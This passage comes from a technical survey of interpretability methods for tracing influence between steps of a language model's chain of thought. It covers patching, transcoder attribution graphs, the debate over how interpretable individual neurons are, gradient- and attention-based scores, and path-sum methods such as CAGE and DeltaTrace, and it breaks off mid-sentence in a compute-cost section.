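Even with perfect alignment, patching finds only what differs between the two texts. Changing "3 boxes" to "2 boxes" can reveal states that hold the number of boxes or something calculated from it. A state that represents the need to subtract is the same in both runs, so patching it does nothing. The experimenter would have to change "sells" to "buys" to find it. If an edit leaves the answer at 7, the logit difference may hardly change between the runs, and dividing by that near-zero change makes the recovery meaningless.

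Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the changed text. Human judges rated its versions equal to human ones in 80% of cases and better in 8%. They judged whether a small edit changed the model's prediction, which is easier to achieve than isolating one cause of that prediction. In one example, GPT-4 replaced "shocked everyone" with "was softer than expected". The new text is longer, which doesn't matter if the experimenter patches only the last position, but it prevents the experimenter from mapping every position.

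When no good changed text is available, researchers sometimes replace a state with zeros, random noise or an average over many examples. Zeros and noise, like masking, can themselves disturb the model. Dutta and colleagues found that zeros disrupted the computation, so they used averages. In a control, Dura and colleagues picked out heads by their response to random activations. Disabling one such group cut accuracy to 12.5%, compared with 38% for heads picked at random. A head that is merely sensitive to disturbance can therefore appear to have a special role in reasoning.

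Replacing a state with an average disrupts the model less. Haklay and colleagues used averages in a test of gender bias because different changed prompts would have identified different components. But the average of the states for 12, 8 and 20 may not represent any number. It also keeps whatever the examples have in common, such as the fact that a number belongs in this position, so the experiment can't detect that the model relies on that information. Averaging by position also requires aligned texts. With any of these replacements, later layers may compensate for the missing information, making a state that the model normally uses look unimportant.

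## Finding edges between features inside one forward pass

Using features as nodes could overcome two limits of patching, because each node would stand for one concept and the experimenter wouldn't need a second text.

Features are hard to find because the numbers in a hidden state don't each stand for a concept. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, so they have to spread each concept over many numbers. Suppose a state has only two numbers, and a model represents "12" as (1, 0), "subtract" as (0, 1) and "pens" as (0.7, 0.7). The state (0.7, 0.7) could mean "pens", or a weak "12" together with a weak "subtract". Most methods for finding features assume that only a few concepts are active at a time, which makes "pens" the better guess.

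### Replacing the feed-forward layers

A transcoder is a second network that imitates the feed-forward part of a layer. It takes the same input and predicts the same output, but computes it through a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active for any one token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input from one layer and adds to the output of that layer and all later ones:

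```
features(l)   =  JumpReLU( E(l) × state(l) )
output(l)     ≈  D(1→l) × features(1)  +  …  +  D(l→l) × features(l)
```

E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalizes error in the predicted outputs. It also penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero.

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024. The largest ones had these properties:

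| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Letting features span layers makes the graphs shorter. When a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders has a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapses them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model amplifies the concept step by step, it misrepresents how the model works.

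Replacing every feed-forward layer gives a replacement model that can run by itself. The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the two models should agree more often on ordinary text. Even so, if the replacement model wrote a whole chain of thought, it would probably soon diverge from the original.

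### How strong an edge is

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a repaired replacement model for each prompt. At every position and layer, they add the transcoder's error back as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors that normalize hidden states at their values from the original run. The repaired model reproduces the original output exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the features work together the way the original model's parts do.

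Freezing makes the rest simple, because with fixed weights an attention head's output is linear in the vectors it combines. The feed-forward layers are not linear, but the features have replaced them. So the direct influence of one feature on another is a product:

```
edge(s → t)  =  a(s) × w(s → t)

w(s → t)     =  sum over layers l from s up to t of   D(s, l)ᵀ × J(l) × E(t)
```

Here a(s) is the activation of the earlier feature s. D(s, l) is the vector that s adds at layer l, and E(t) is the vector that determines how strongly t responds to its input. The matrix J(l) carries the added vector to the position and layer of t by every route that passes through frozen attention or unchanged hidden states. It excludes routes through other features, which are separate edges.

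For example, suppose that a feature for "12 minus 5" becomes active at the second "=" in the pens trace. With only one attention head and invented numbers, its input could be:

```
                     activation     attention     match      edge
"12" feature             2       ×     0.5     ×    3     =   3.0
"5" feature              4       ×     0.25    ×    2     =   2.0
error term                                                    0.5
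total input to "12 minus 5"                                   5.5
```

The match measures how well the vector a feature adds fits the one the target responds to. If the target's threshold is 1, it becomes active at 5.5, and the edges account for the full 5.5.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* built linear graphs of this kind for GPT-2 Small in 2024. Ameisen and colleagues later added cross-layer features and error nodes. Their full graph, called an attribution graph, has four kinds of node: features, input tokens, error terms and possible output tokens.

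### What a single pass can contain

In a chain of thought, much of the arithmetic happens between an equals sign and the next number, and a sentence graph reduces it to a single arrow. Ameisen and colleagues traced "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found parallel paths. Some estimate the sum's approximate size, while another works out its last digit from features for 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for 9, it answered 91, not the 92 they would get if the last digit came from 6 + 6.

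The model can also take reasoning steps without writing them down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", as well as a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, which no graph of the written text could contain.

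In another example, the model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet and ends it with "rabbit". The graph for that last word leads back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active. Changing these features at the line break changed the probability of the final word, but changing them at other tokens had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

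These are success cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

### How much survives pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that together hold about 80% of the influence on the output, counting indirect routes, and then the edges that hold about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. They give these figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

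| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph explains, with pruned nodes and error terms counting as unexplained. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only routes to the output that start at the input tokens, not those that start at an error term. In one example graph, built with cross-layer transcoders and pruned with the default settings, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With ordinary transcoders, the graph for the same prompt had scores of 0.78 and 0.37, so cross-layer features helped mainly by increasing the share of influence that could be traced back to the input tokens.

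Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling, almost all nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal.

Suppression causes a different kind of gap, because by default the graph contains only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why a model answered when it should have declined, a researcher needs to know why those missing "can't answer" features stayed off. The same problem could arise in a reasoning trace when the model never starts a check.

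### What the interventions test

An attribution graph describes the repaired replacement model exactly, but is only a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model, usually by setting them to the negative of their normal value, and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. For 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted.

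This support is limited because some of the agreement is automatic. The researchers keep the attention weights frozen during the test too, and hold the feed-forward outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. If the graph contains A → B → C, suppressing A then weakens B almost by construction. The informative evidence comes from whether C and the output also change as predicted.

Errors grow over these longer routes. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the agreement got much worse over several layers. They often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, which they attribute to features capturing only part of the mechanism. For the case studies, they usually tried several ranges of layers and chose the one with the largest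 effect. The tests are therefore better evidence for the main routes in those examples than for the strength of any particular edge.

### Why the model attended to that token

The frozen attention weights are probably the most serious limitation for reasoning. In the pens trace, a graph for the final answer could show that the colon after "Answer" received the 7 from the second step, but not why the colon attended to the 7 rather than the 12. In a trace with 144 sentences, picking the right earlier result may be a large part of what the model has to do.

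In a simple example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model predicts "Sally" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attends to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The researchers found features for "correct answer" through separate investigation, and interventions showed that these features mattered.

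The interventions can't reveal this gap because they also freeze the attention weights, so suppressing a feature that directs attention would seem to have little effect.

An attention score can be broken down too, but into pairs of features, because the query and the key are each approximately a sum of contributions from features:

```
score(t, i)  =  sum over features f at t and g at i of   a(f) × a(g) × m(f, g)
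```

The factor m(f, g) comes from the attention head's weights. In the Aunt Sally example, f could be "this word is Aunt" and g could be "the word before was Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a later extension of circuit tracing, uses this approach to trace attention scores through pairs of features.

The number of feature pairs is a problem. If two positions each have 235 active features, a single head has about 55,000 pairs for those positions alone. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that several heads may share one function, in which case examining each head separately could be misleading.

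A score is also not yet an attention weight, because positions compete. Suppose the Aunt pair adds 3 to the score of "Sally", everything else adds 1, and there is only one other position:

| Score of other position | Weight on "Sally" with the pair | Without the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 5% |

The pair contributes 3 in both rows, but the resulting weight depends on the competitor's score. Fully explaining why the model used one earlier result would also require explaining why the alternatives scored lower.

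### Naming the features

A graph of unnamed features is hard to use, and naming the features takes a lot of work. Features that respond to a particular word or promote a particular output are fairly easy to label, but those in the middle layers are harder. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

They mislabeled features even in arithmetic. Using only text examples, they mistook a feature for "6 plus 9" for one for "sum ends in 5", and noticed the error only when they could check it on every two-digit addition. Few concepts in ordinary reasoning can be checked this completely.

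Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher wants. For example, twelve prompts all made Claude 3.5 Haiku continue with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. The researchers therefore group related features by hand, and none of the automatic methods they tried could replace this. The labels and groups in a published graph depend partly on judgement, and labelling and grouping features by hand isn't realistic for thousands of tokens.

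### The dispute over neurons

If the model's own neurons were easy to interpret, researchers could use them as nodes and skip the transcoder. Nick Cammarata argued that most of them are in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and previously helped establish the opposite view.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. He argues that when a neuron seems to do several things, those things usually stem from one concept.

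He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole appears to be one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative.) He warns that these figures depend on the criteria used, such as whether weak activations count.

Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on Substack that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a direct comparison. A closer comparison is with new results on GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in that model. The difference is too large to be chance, but better tools, a looser definition of "interpretable", or both could explain it.

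Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of the examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can have other effects in combination. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. *Media Monitor* also reports Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center's estimate that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

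A causal graph needs to be small, even if each neuron in it has one main function. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and many may be active at once. When Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons as nodes, ignoring weakly active ones, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on all their measures. The comparison used their 18-layer model, so neurons could do better in larger models, and they expected that neuron graphs would still yield interesting insights. A graph that kept every neuron would have the clear advantage of needing no error terms for the feed-forward layers, but using neurons wouldn't solve the problem of frozen attention.

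### From one token to a whole trace

Each attribution graph explains one output token. In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes these graphs for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Ameisen and colleagues tested the method mostly on short passages and didn't join the graphs of successive tokens into a graph of a trace. Meherab and colleagues made a small-scale attempt to link features in GPT-2 Medium, but their concept graphs combine many questions, so they aren't graphs of a single trace either.

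A joined graph would be valuable because it could separate routes that pass through the written reasoning from routes that bypass it, and this difference distinguishes model A from model B. In the pens trace, one route might lead from the features that produced the written "7", through that token, to the final "7". Another might lead directly from features at the question to the answer.

Later text can't change earlier features, so the features at "12" and the edges between them are the same whether the researcher wants to explain the second step or the answer. One pass over the finished trace provides all the features. The researcher then adds an output node for each written token and connects it to the same token as an input to the next pass.

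The strength of that connection is harder to define. Edges into an output node measure contributions to the token's logit, but the next pass receives only the chosen token. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logit of "12". If the token's probability is 0.99, removing the feature lowers it only to 0.97, and the model will almost certainly still write "12". If the probability is 0.5, it falls to 0.27. Equal edges can therefore have very different effects on the text, so the joined graph would need to account for the token's probability. It would also be valid only for the trace as written, since a different token would change the features and attention weights after it.

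The size of the graph is another obstacle. At 235 active features per token, a trace of 4,208 tokens has about 989,000 active features, and the standard method needs a separate backward pass through the model to find the edges into each one. Ameisen and colleagues suggest expanding only the most influential nodes for longer prompts, which would reduce the number of passes but could miss influence spread in small amounts across many nodes.

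The unexplained parts would also accumulate. If each single-token graph had a replacement score of 0.61, like the example above, only about 23% of the influence would be traceable through three graphs in a row (0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61), and less than 1% through ten.

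## Estimating edges from gradients and attention, and summing indirect paths

Patching every hidden state takes one run of the model per state, or about 202,000 runs for an average trace in *Thought Anchors*. Gradients estimate the effects of all these patches in a single backward pass, the same kind of calculation used in training. The pass starts at one output, such as the log probability of the final "7" in the pens trace, and works back through the layers. It calculates how fast the output would change if each number in the earlier hidden states changed slightly.

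How much compute gradients save depends on the graph. One backward pass estimates how much every earlier node affects one outcome, while deleting one node shows its effect on everything after it. Finding all the arrows between 144 sentences therefore takes about 144 passes with either method. Gradients help most when the researcher wants to explain a single outcome, or when the nodes are as fine-grained as hidden states.

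### From a slope to an effect

To turn a gradient into an arrow, the researcher multiplies it by the size of the intervention:

```
estimated effect of i  =  ( gradient of F at x(i) )  ·  ( x′(i) − x(i) )
```

F is the log probability of the later text, x(i) is the vector at the earlier token, and x′(i) is its replacement. This first-order estimate assumes that the slope of F stays the same over the whole change.

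That assumption can fail badly. In the patching example, changing the number of boxes moved the logit difference between "7" and "3" from +4 to −4. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "7" falls from 0.982 to 0.018:

```
                                slope        change      drop in log probability
slope at the original text      0.018    ×     8     =     0.14
slope at the changed text       0.982    ×     8     =     7.86
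actual drop                                                4.00
```

The estimate from the original text is too small by a factor of 28. When a token's probability is close to 1, a small perturbation hardly affects it, even if a larger one would change the answer. This is a problem for calculations, where the next token is often nearly certain. Using the logit difference as the outcome avoids this problem, but slopes inside the model also change, for example where attention concentrates on one token.

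Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the slope over several points between the original input and a reference. Here the average would approach 0.5, which gives the correct drop of 4. But the method needs a backward pass for each point, so using 20 points takes 20 passes.

### Attention weights as arrows

Attention weights take even less extra compute, because the model calculates them anyway. They add up to 1 at each position, so they look like ready-made arrow strengths. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, multiplies them from layer to layer. For example, if the attention weight from the colon after "Answer" to the full stop before it is 0.5, and the weight from that full stop to the "7" one layer lower is 0.4, this path scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

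A token can receive a lot of attention and still have little influence. Suppose a head at the colon gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token of the text and 0.2 to the "7". The head copies a vector from each token, multiplied by its attention weight. If the first token's vector has length 0.1 and the vector at the "7" has length 5, the contributions have lengths 0.07 and 1.0, so the token with less attention contributes far more. Later layers may then cancel what the head copied or not use it.

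Information flow routes (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) is a method that uses more than the attention weights. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it represents a prediction as a graph of token states and model components and follows the contributions through that graph. This accounts for the small vector at the first token. But like the attribution graphs in the previous section, the method still takes the attention weights as given, so it misses tokens that matter because they change where the model attends.

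### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues looked for attention heads that repeatedly attend to the same few sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention between each pair of sentences at least four apart, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones. They ranked the heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far from the rest. The top-ranked heads are the "receiver heads".

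Which heads act as receiver heads is fairly stable across problems. Heads' kurtosis scores on one half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads, but random heads reached 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. The favoured sentences were mostly plans, expressions of doubt and checks, while calculations received little attention.

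The evidence that these sentences influence the rest of the trace is weaker. A sentence's receiver-head score had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling, and 0.19 under masking. A sentence's position also affects its score, which complicates the comparison. Late in a trace, attention is divided among more sentences, which lowers the scores of late sentences, but their closeness to the text that follows raises them. Bogdan and colleagues didn't correct for this beyond leaving out the nearest sentences, though they found no reason in exploratory checks to think it invalidated their findings.

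The disabling experiment in the section on nodes used these same heads. With 512 heads disabled, the gap in accuracy between disabling receiver heads and disabling a control group from the same layers was statistically significant (p = 0.02). With 256 disabled, accuracy was 48.8% without the receiver heads and 52.7% without the control group, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. So receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but only when more than a quarter of all heads are disabled. The experiment doesn't test whether they matter because of the sentences they attend to.

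A receiver-head score is also assigned to a single sentence rather than a pair of sentences, so it can help identify which nodes to investigate but not the edges between them. But it takes almost no compute.

### Adding up the paths

Whatever the source of the scores, a table of direct effects leaves out influence that passes through written steps. In the pens trace, the answer may depend on the boxes mainly because step 1 does. CAGE, a method that Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced, fills this gap in four steps:

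1. Use any attribution method to score the direct influence of each earlier unit, including the units of the question, on each unit the model wrote.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each row of the table by its sum, so that the influences on a unit add up to 1.
4. Multiply the scores along every path and add up the paths.

(Walker and Ewetz also call the result an attribution graph, but its nodes are pieces of text, whereas Ameisen and colleagues' graphs contain features.)

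Here is an invented table for the pens trace after the third step. "Boxes" stands for "3 boxes of 4 pens" and "sale" for "sells 5".

| Influence on | Boxes | Sale | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Step 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | – |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The direct scores rate the boxes and the sale equally, at 0.05 each. They also give 0.90 of the credit for the answer to the model's own steps, which says little about the question. To trace this credit back, CAGE puts the table into a square matrix A, with rows of zeros for the question, and computes

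```
total influence  =  A (I − A)⁻¹  =  A + A² + A³ + …
```

I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct arrows, A² the paths made of two arrows, A³ those made of three, and so on. The series ends by itself because no arrow points backwards. In the example it ends at A³:

| Paths to the answer | Boxes | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the question | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Through one step | 0.170 | 0.250 |
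| Through both steps | 0.432 | 0.048 |
| Total | 0.652 | 0.348 |

For example, the 0.170 is the sum of the path through step 1 (0.1 × 0.9) and the path through step 2 (0.8 × 0.1). The 0.432 comes from a single path (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9), which makes up two thirds of the boxes' total. The two totals add up to 1 because each unit passes on as much credit as it receives.

A score of 0.652 is a share of the credit and doesn't predict what an edit would do. Normalizing the scores also assigns all the credit to the text. Raw scores of 3 and 1 become 0.75 and 0.25, but so do 0.03 and 0.01. A line that the model would have written almost regardless of the context therefore passes on as much credit as one that depended heavily on it.

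### What a path sum assumes

In a linear causal model, multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding up the products gives the exact total effect. Language models aren't linear, and Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not a description of the model's internal computation.

The more serious problem is that two real arrows may not form a real path, as with model C in the section on nodes. In a sentence graph of its trace, CAGE would assign step 1 an indirect influence on the answer when it has none. A token graph could avoid this, but Walker and Ewetz used sentences in their experiments, and for methods that score tokens they averaged over all token pairs between two sentences.

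### How CAGE performed

They tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five ways of scoring direct influence. For each scoring method, they compared the path sums with the direct scores alone.

One test inserted the distractor "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences of school mathematics problems. Coverage is the proportion of real sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. Compared with the direct scores, CAGE raised coverage by 40% on average and by at most 134%, from 0.196 to 0.458. It did better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

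Those gains came mainly from the methods that remove or replace text. For the two that use integrated gradients, the change ranged from a 6% loss to a 20% gain. Summing paths can't correct wrong edges, and the underlying scores were also erratic. With integrated gradients, coverage after summing was 0.64 on the 3B Llama model but only 0.15 on the 8B one.

Coverage is also a fairly crude measure. In the pens example, an equal share is 0.5, so any score between 0.25 and 0.75 counts. The path sums (0.652 and 0.348) pass, but so do the direct scores, which split the question's credit evenly. Coverage measures whether a method finds the relevant sentences, and it would penalize a method for correctly finding that one of them mattered much more than the others.

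The deletion tests are more consistent. Walker and Ewetz removed the question's sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE beat the direct scores in all 120 comparisons, by 11% on average on a fact-listing task and a question-answering dataset, and by 16% on the mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the indirect paths carry useful information. But both tests evaluate only the scores of the question's sentences, so the arrows between the model's own steps could be partly wrong without affecting either result.

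### Stopping early or following every path

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlashTrace, which also addresses credit that stops at the model's own reasoning. FlashTrace scores a whole span of output at once instead of running a separate calculation for each token. It then traces the credit assigned to intermediate tokens back to their sources, repeating this step for a limited number of rounds.

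The pens table shows how stopping early can mislead. If we count only paths through at most one step, the boxes have 0.22 and the sale has 0.30, so the sale seems more important. The remaining 0.48 is still at step 1. The last round passes it on, mostly to the boxes, which then rank above the sale.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar case in a model that reasons about images. In their example, the badge on an officer's cap was evidence for the answer. Direct scores ranked the relevant piece of the image 164th out of 176. Following the strongest path moved it up to 51st, and adding up all paths moved it to 2nd. Their method, VTrace, uses nearly the same formula as CAGE but multiplies each path by a damping factor γ for every arrow in it:

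```
total influence  =  (I − γW)⁻¹ − I  =  γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …
```

W is the table of direct scores, divided by its largest entry. Removing the indirect paths raised VTrace's deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.187 to 0.273. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, VTrace scored 0.178 and FlashTrace 0.241. VTrace also adjusts the balance between image and text, so the number of paths doesn't explain the whole difference.

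Nothing in the trace determines the right value of the damping factor γ, and the choice can change the conclusion. If CAGE's pens table used a γ of 0.5, the boxes' share would fall from 65% to 57%. With γ below about 0.21, the sale would rank first.

### The cost of dropping negative scores

CAGE's second step removes every negative arrow, meaning one where earlier text makes later text less likely. This can misrepresent a trace in which the model corrects itself, such as: "3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 5 = 17. Wait, the shop sells 5. 12 − 5 = 7. Answer: 7". The 17 is a competing answer to 7, so its direct arrow to the final answer is probably negative. But it may also prompt the "Wait", which leads to the right subtraction. CAGE would delete the negative arrow and keep the positive path, so the graph would show the mistake only as support for the answer.

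The "Wait" has a similar problem, since it works partly by making the model less likely to repeat the 17. If the model later mentions the 17 to compare the two results, the arrow from the "Wait" to that mention could be negative, and CAGE would drop it. The graph would then leave out an important part of the backtracking it was meant to explain.

Negative arrows occur in real traces. In the page-number trace from *Thought Anchors*, a line counting the eights in the tens place lowered by 0.16 the probability of a later decision to recheck every step.

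Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because these scores can make the path sum unstable. Two negative arrows in a row give a positive product, so a path's sign flips with each negative arrow, and paths with opposite signs can cancel. Large scores are a separate problem because they multiply along a path. If every raw arrow had a strength of 3, a path of ten arrows would score 59,049.

Their own comparison supports scaling the rows much more than dropping the signs. On 100 questions with Qwen3 8B, they tried three versions with two kinds of direct score (lower is better):

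| Version | Scores from removing sentences | Attention × integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No negatives, rows scaled | 0.186 | 0.351 |
| No negatives, rows not scaled | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Negatives kept, rows not scaled | 0.214 | 0.354 |

Leaving out the scaling raised the first score by 0.026, and also keeping the negative values added only another 0.002. The second kind of score differed little between versions, with the version without scaling slightly better than the standard one. None of the versions both keeps the signs and scales the rows. Dividing each row by the sum of its absolute values would do both. No total could then exceed 1 in absolute value, so the totals would no longer explode, although paths with opposite signs could still cancel.

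### Keeping the signs

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) produces signed scores and avoids the first-order error. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-sequence marker in place of every prompt token under study. It then divides the difference in the response's log probability among those tokens.

The division works backwards through the model, like a gradient. At each operation, DeltaTrace replaces the slope at one point (the tangent) with the slope between the two runs (the secant):

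```
tangent   =  f′( a original )

secant    =  ( f( a original ) − f( a masked ) )  /  ( a original − a masked )
```

In the earlier example, the log probability changed by 4.0 while the logit difference changed by 8, so the secant slope is 0.5.

Attention needs an extra rule because the weight and the copied value can both change. Suppose the weight is 0.2 in the masked run and 0.6 in the original, and the value is 1 and 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. Ordinary gradients at the original run would give 3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4. DeltaTrace uses the averages of the two runs:

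```
credit for the weight   =  average value 2      ×  change in weight 0.4   =  0.8
credit for the value    =  average weight 0.4   ×  change in value 2      =  0.8
total                                                                        1.6
```

With such a rule for every operation, the tokens' scores add up exactly to the measured difference. Individual scores still depend on a convention. If the weight changed first, it would get 0.4 and the value would get 1.2, but if the value changed first, the weight would get 1.2. DeltaTrace averages the two results, which is reasonable, but other divisions would give the same total.

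Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 tasks with 1,243 examples that the FlashTrace project had released. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on ten tasks. Here are the results for five of the 13 (lower is better):

| Task | Information flow routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the values for 2 keys | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Find the values for 8 keys | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
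| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.075 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MoreHopQA (combining facts) | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| MATH | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |

FlashTrace beat all five older methods on 12 of the 13 tasks, often by a small margin. DeltaTrace's largest absolute improvement over FlashTrace was on MATH. It also did much better on a retrieval task with eight values for one key (0.116 against 0.183), so its gains weren't limited to reasoning problems. The test suits DeltaTrace because it replaces tokens with the same end-of-sequence marker that DeltaTrace uses as its reference.

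A second test doesn't have this problem. It measures how much of the evidence marked by annotators appears among the top-ranked tokens. When the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace found 88% of the evidence, information flow routes 79% and FlashTrace 77%. It is a little surprising that FlashTrace, with three rounds of tracing, didn't beat the simpler information flow routes on a task made of indirect links.

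The tests provide little evidence about whether the negative scores are correct. Liang and colleagues set these scores to zero for the evidence test. The deletion test uses them only to rank tokens, and when the response's probability rises, it records the lowest probability so far instead. Its result therefore doesn't reflect the rise that removing a token with a negative score should cause.

DeltaTrace also doesn't produce a graph of the trace, since it scores prompt tokens for a chosen part of the response. In most of these tests, that part was the whole response. Removing the boxes then lowers the score partly because "3 × 4 = 12" becomes less likely, even in model B, whose answer doesn't use that step. Scoring only the answer would avoid this but would miss most of the boxes' influence in model A, because the written steps would stay in place.

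A researcher could use DeltaTrace to get directed edges between steps by scoring each step in turn, with everything before it as the prompt. That would give a table of signed scores, which a path sum with absolute-value scaling could combine. Liang and colleagues don't test DeltaTrace this way.

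## Fitting the graph to a compute budget

Scoring every step of a trace separately multiplies the compute for one run by the number of steps. This is feasible with sentences as nodes, but the compute required rises steeply as the nodes get smaller. The table gives estimates for two traces. The first has 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences, the averages Bogdan and colleagues report for their 14-billion-parameter model. The second has 65,536 tokens, with sentences of the same length.

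| Experiment | Runs | Tokens processed | GPU time | Tokens for long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate for one outcome | 1 | 13,000 | 4 seconds | 0.2 million |
| Masking or deleting each sentence | 144 | 0.6 million | 3 minutes | 147 million |
| Deleting each token | 4,208 | 17.7 million | 1.4 hours | 4.3 billion |
| Resampling at each sentence | 14,400 | 30 million | 2.4 hours | 7.3 billion |
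| Patching each hidden state | 202,000 | 850 million | 2.8 days | 206 billion |
| Testing each attention link | 425 million | 1.8 trillion | 16 years | 6.8 quadrillion |

All of these figures are arithmetic, not measurements. They leave out the question and assume that:

- every run on fixed text processes the whole trace
- a rollout is as long as the part of the trace it replaces, or 2,104 tokens on average
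- a backward pass costs as much as two forward passes
- each token takes two operations per parameter, on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second

The estimated time for resampling is probably too low, because generating a rollout token by token leaves much of the GPU idle unless many rollouts run together. Wei and colleagues call resampling "significantly more expensive" than their own method. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts, or about 121 million tokens for this trace.

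The long trace has almost 16 times as many tokens, but most of the compute requirements rise by a factor of about 240, because there are more nodes to test and each test processes more text. Testing single attention links takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

### Storing the attention weights

Memory can run out before time does. Each of the model's 1,920 attention heads (40 in each of 48 layers) has one weight for every pair of a token and itself or an earlier token. At 2 bytes per weight, storing them all takes

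```
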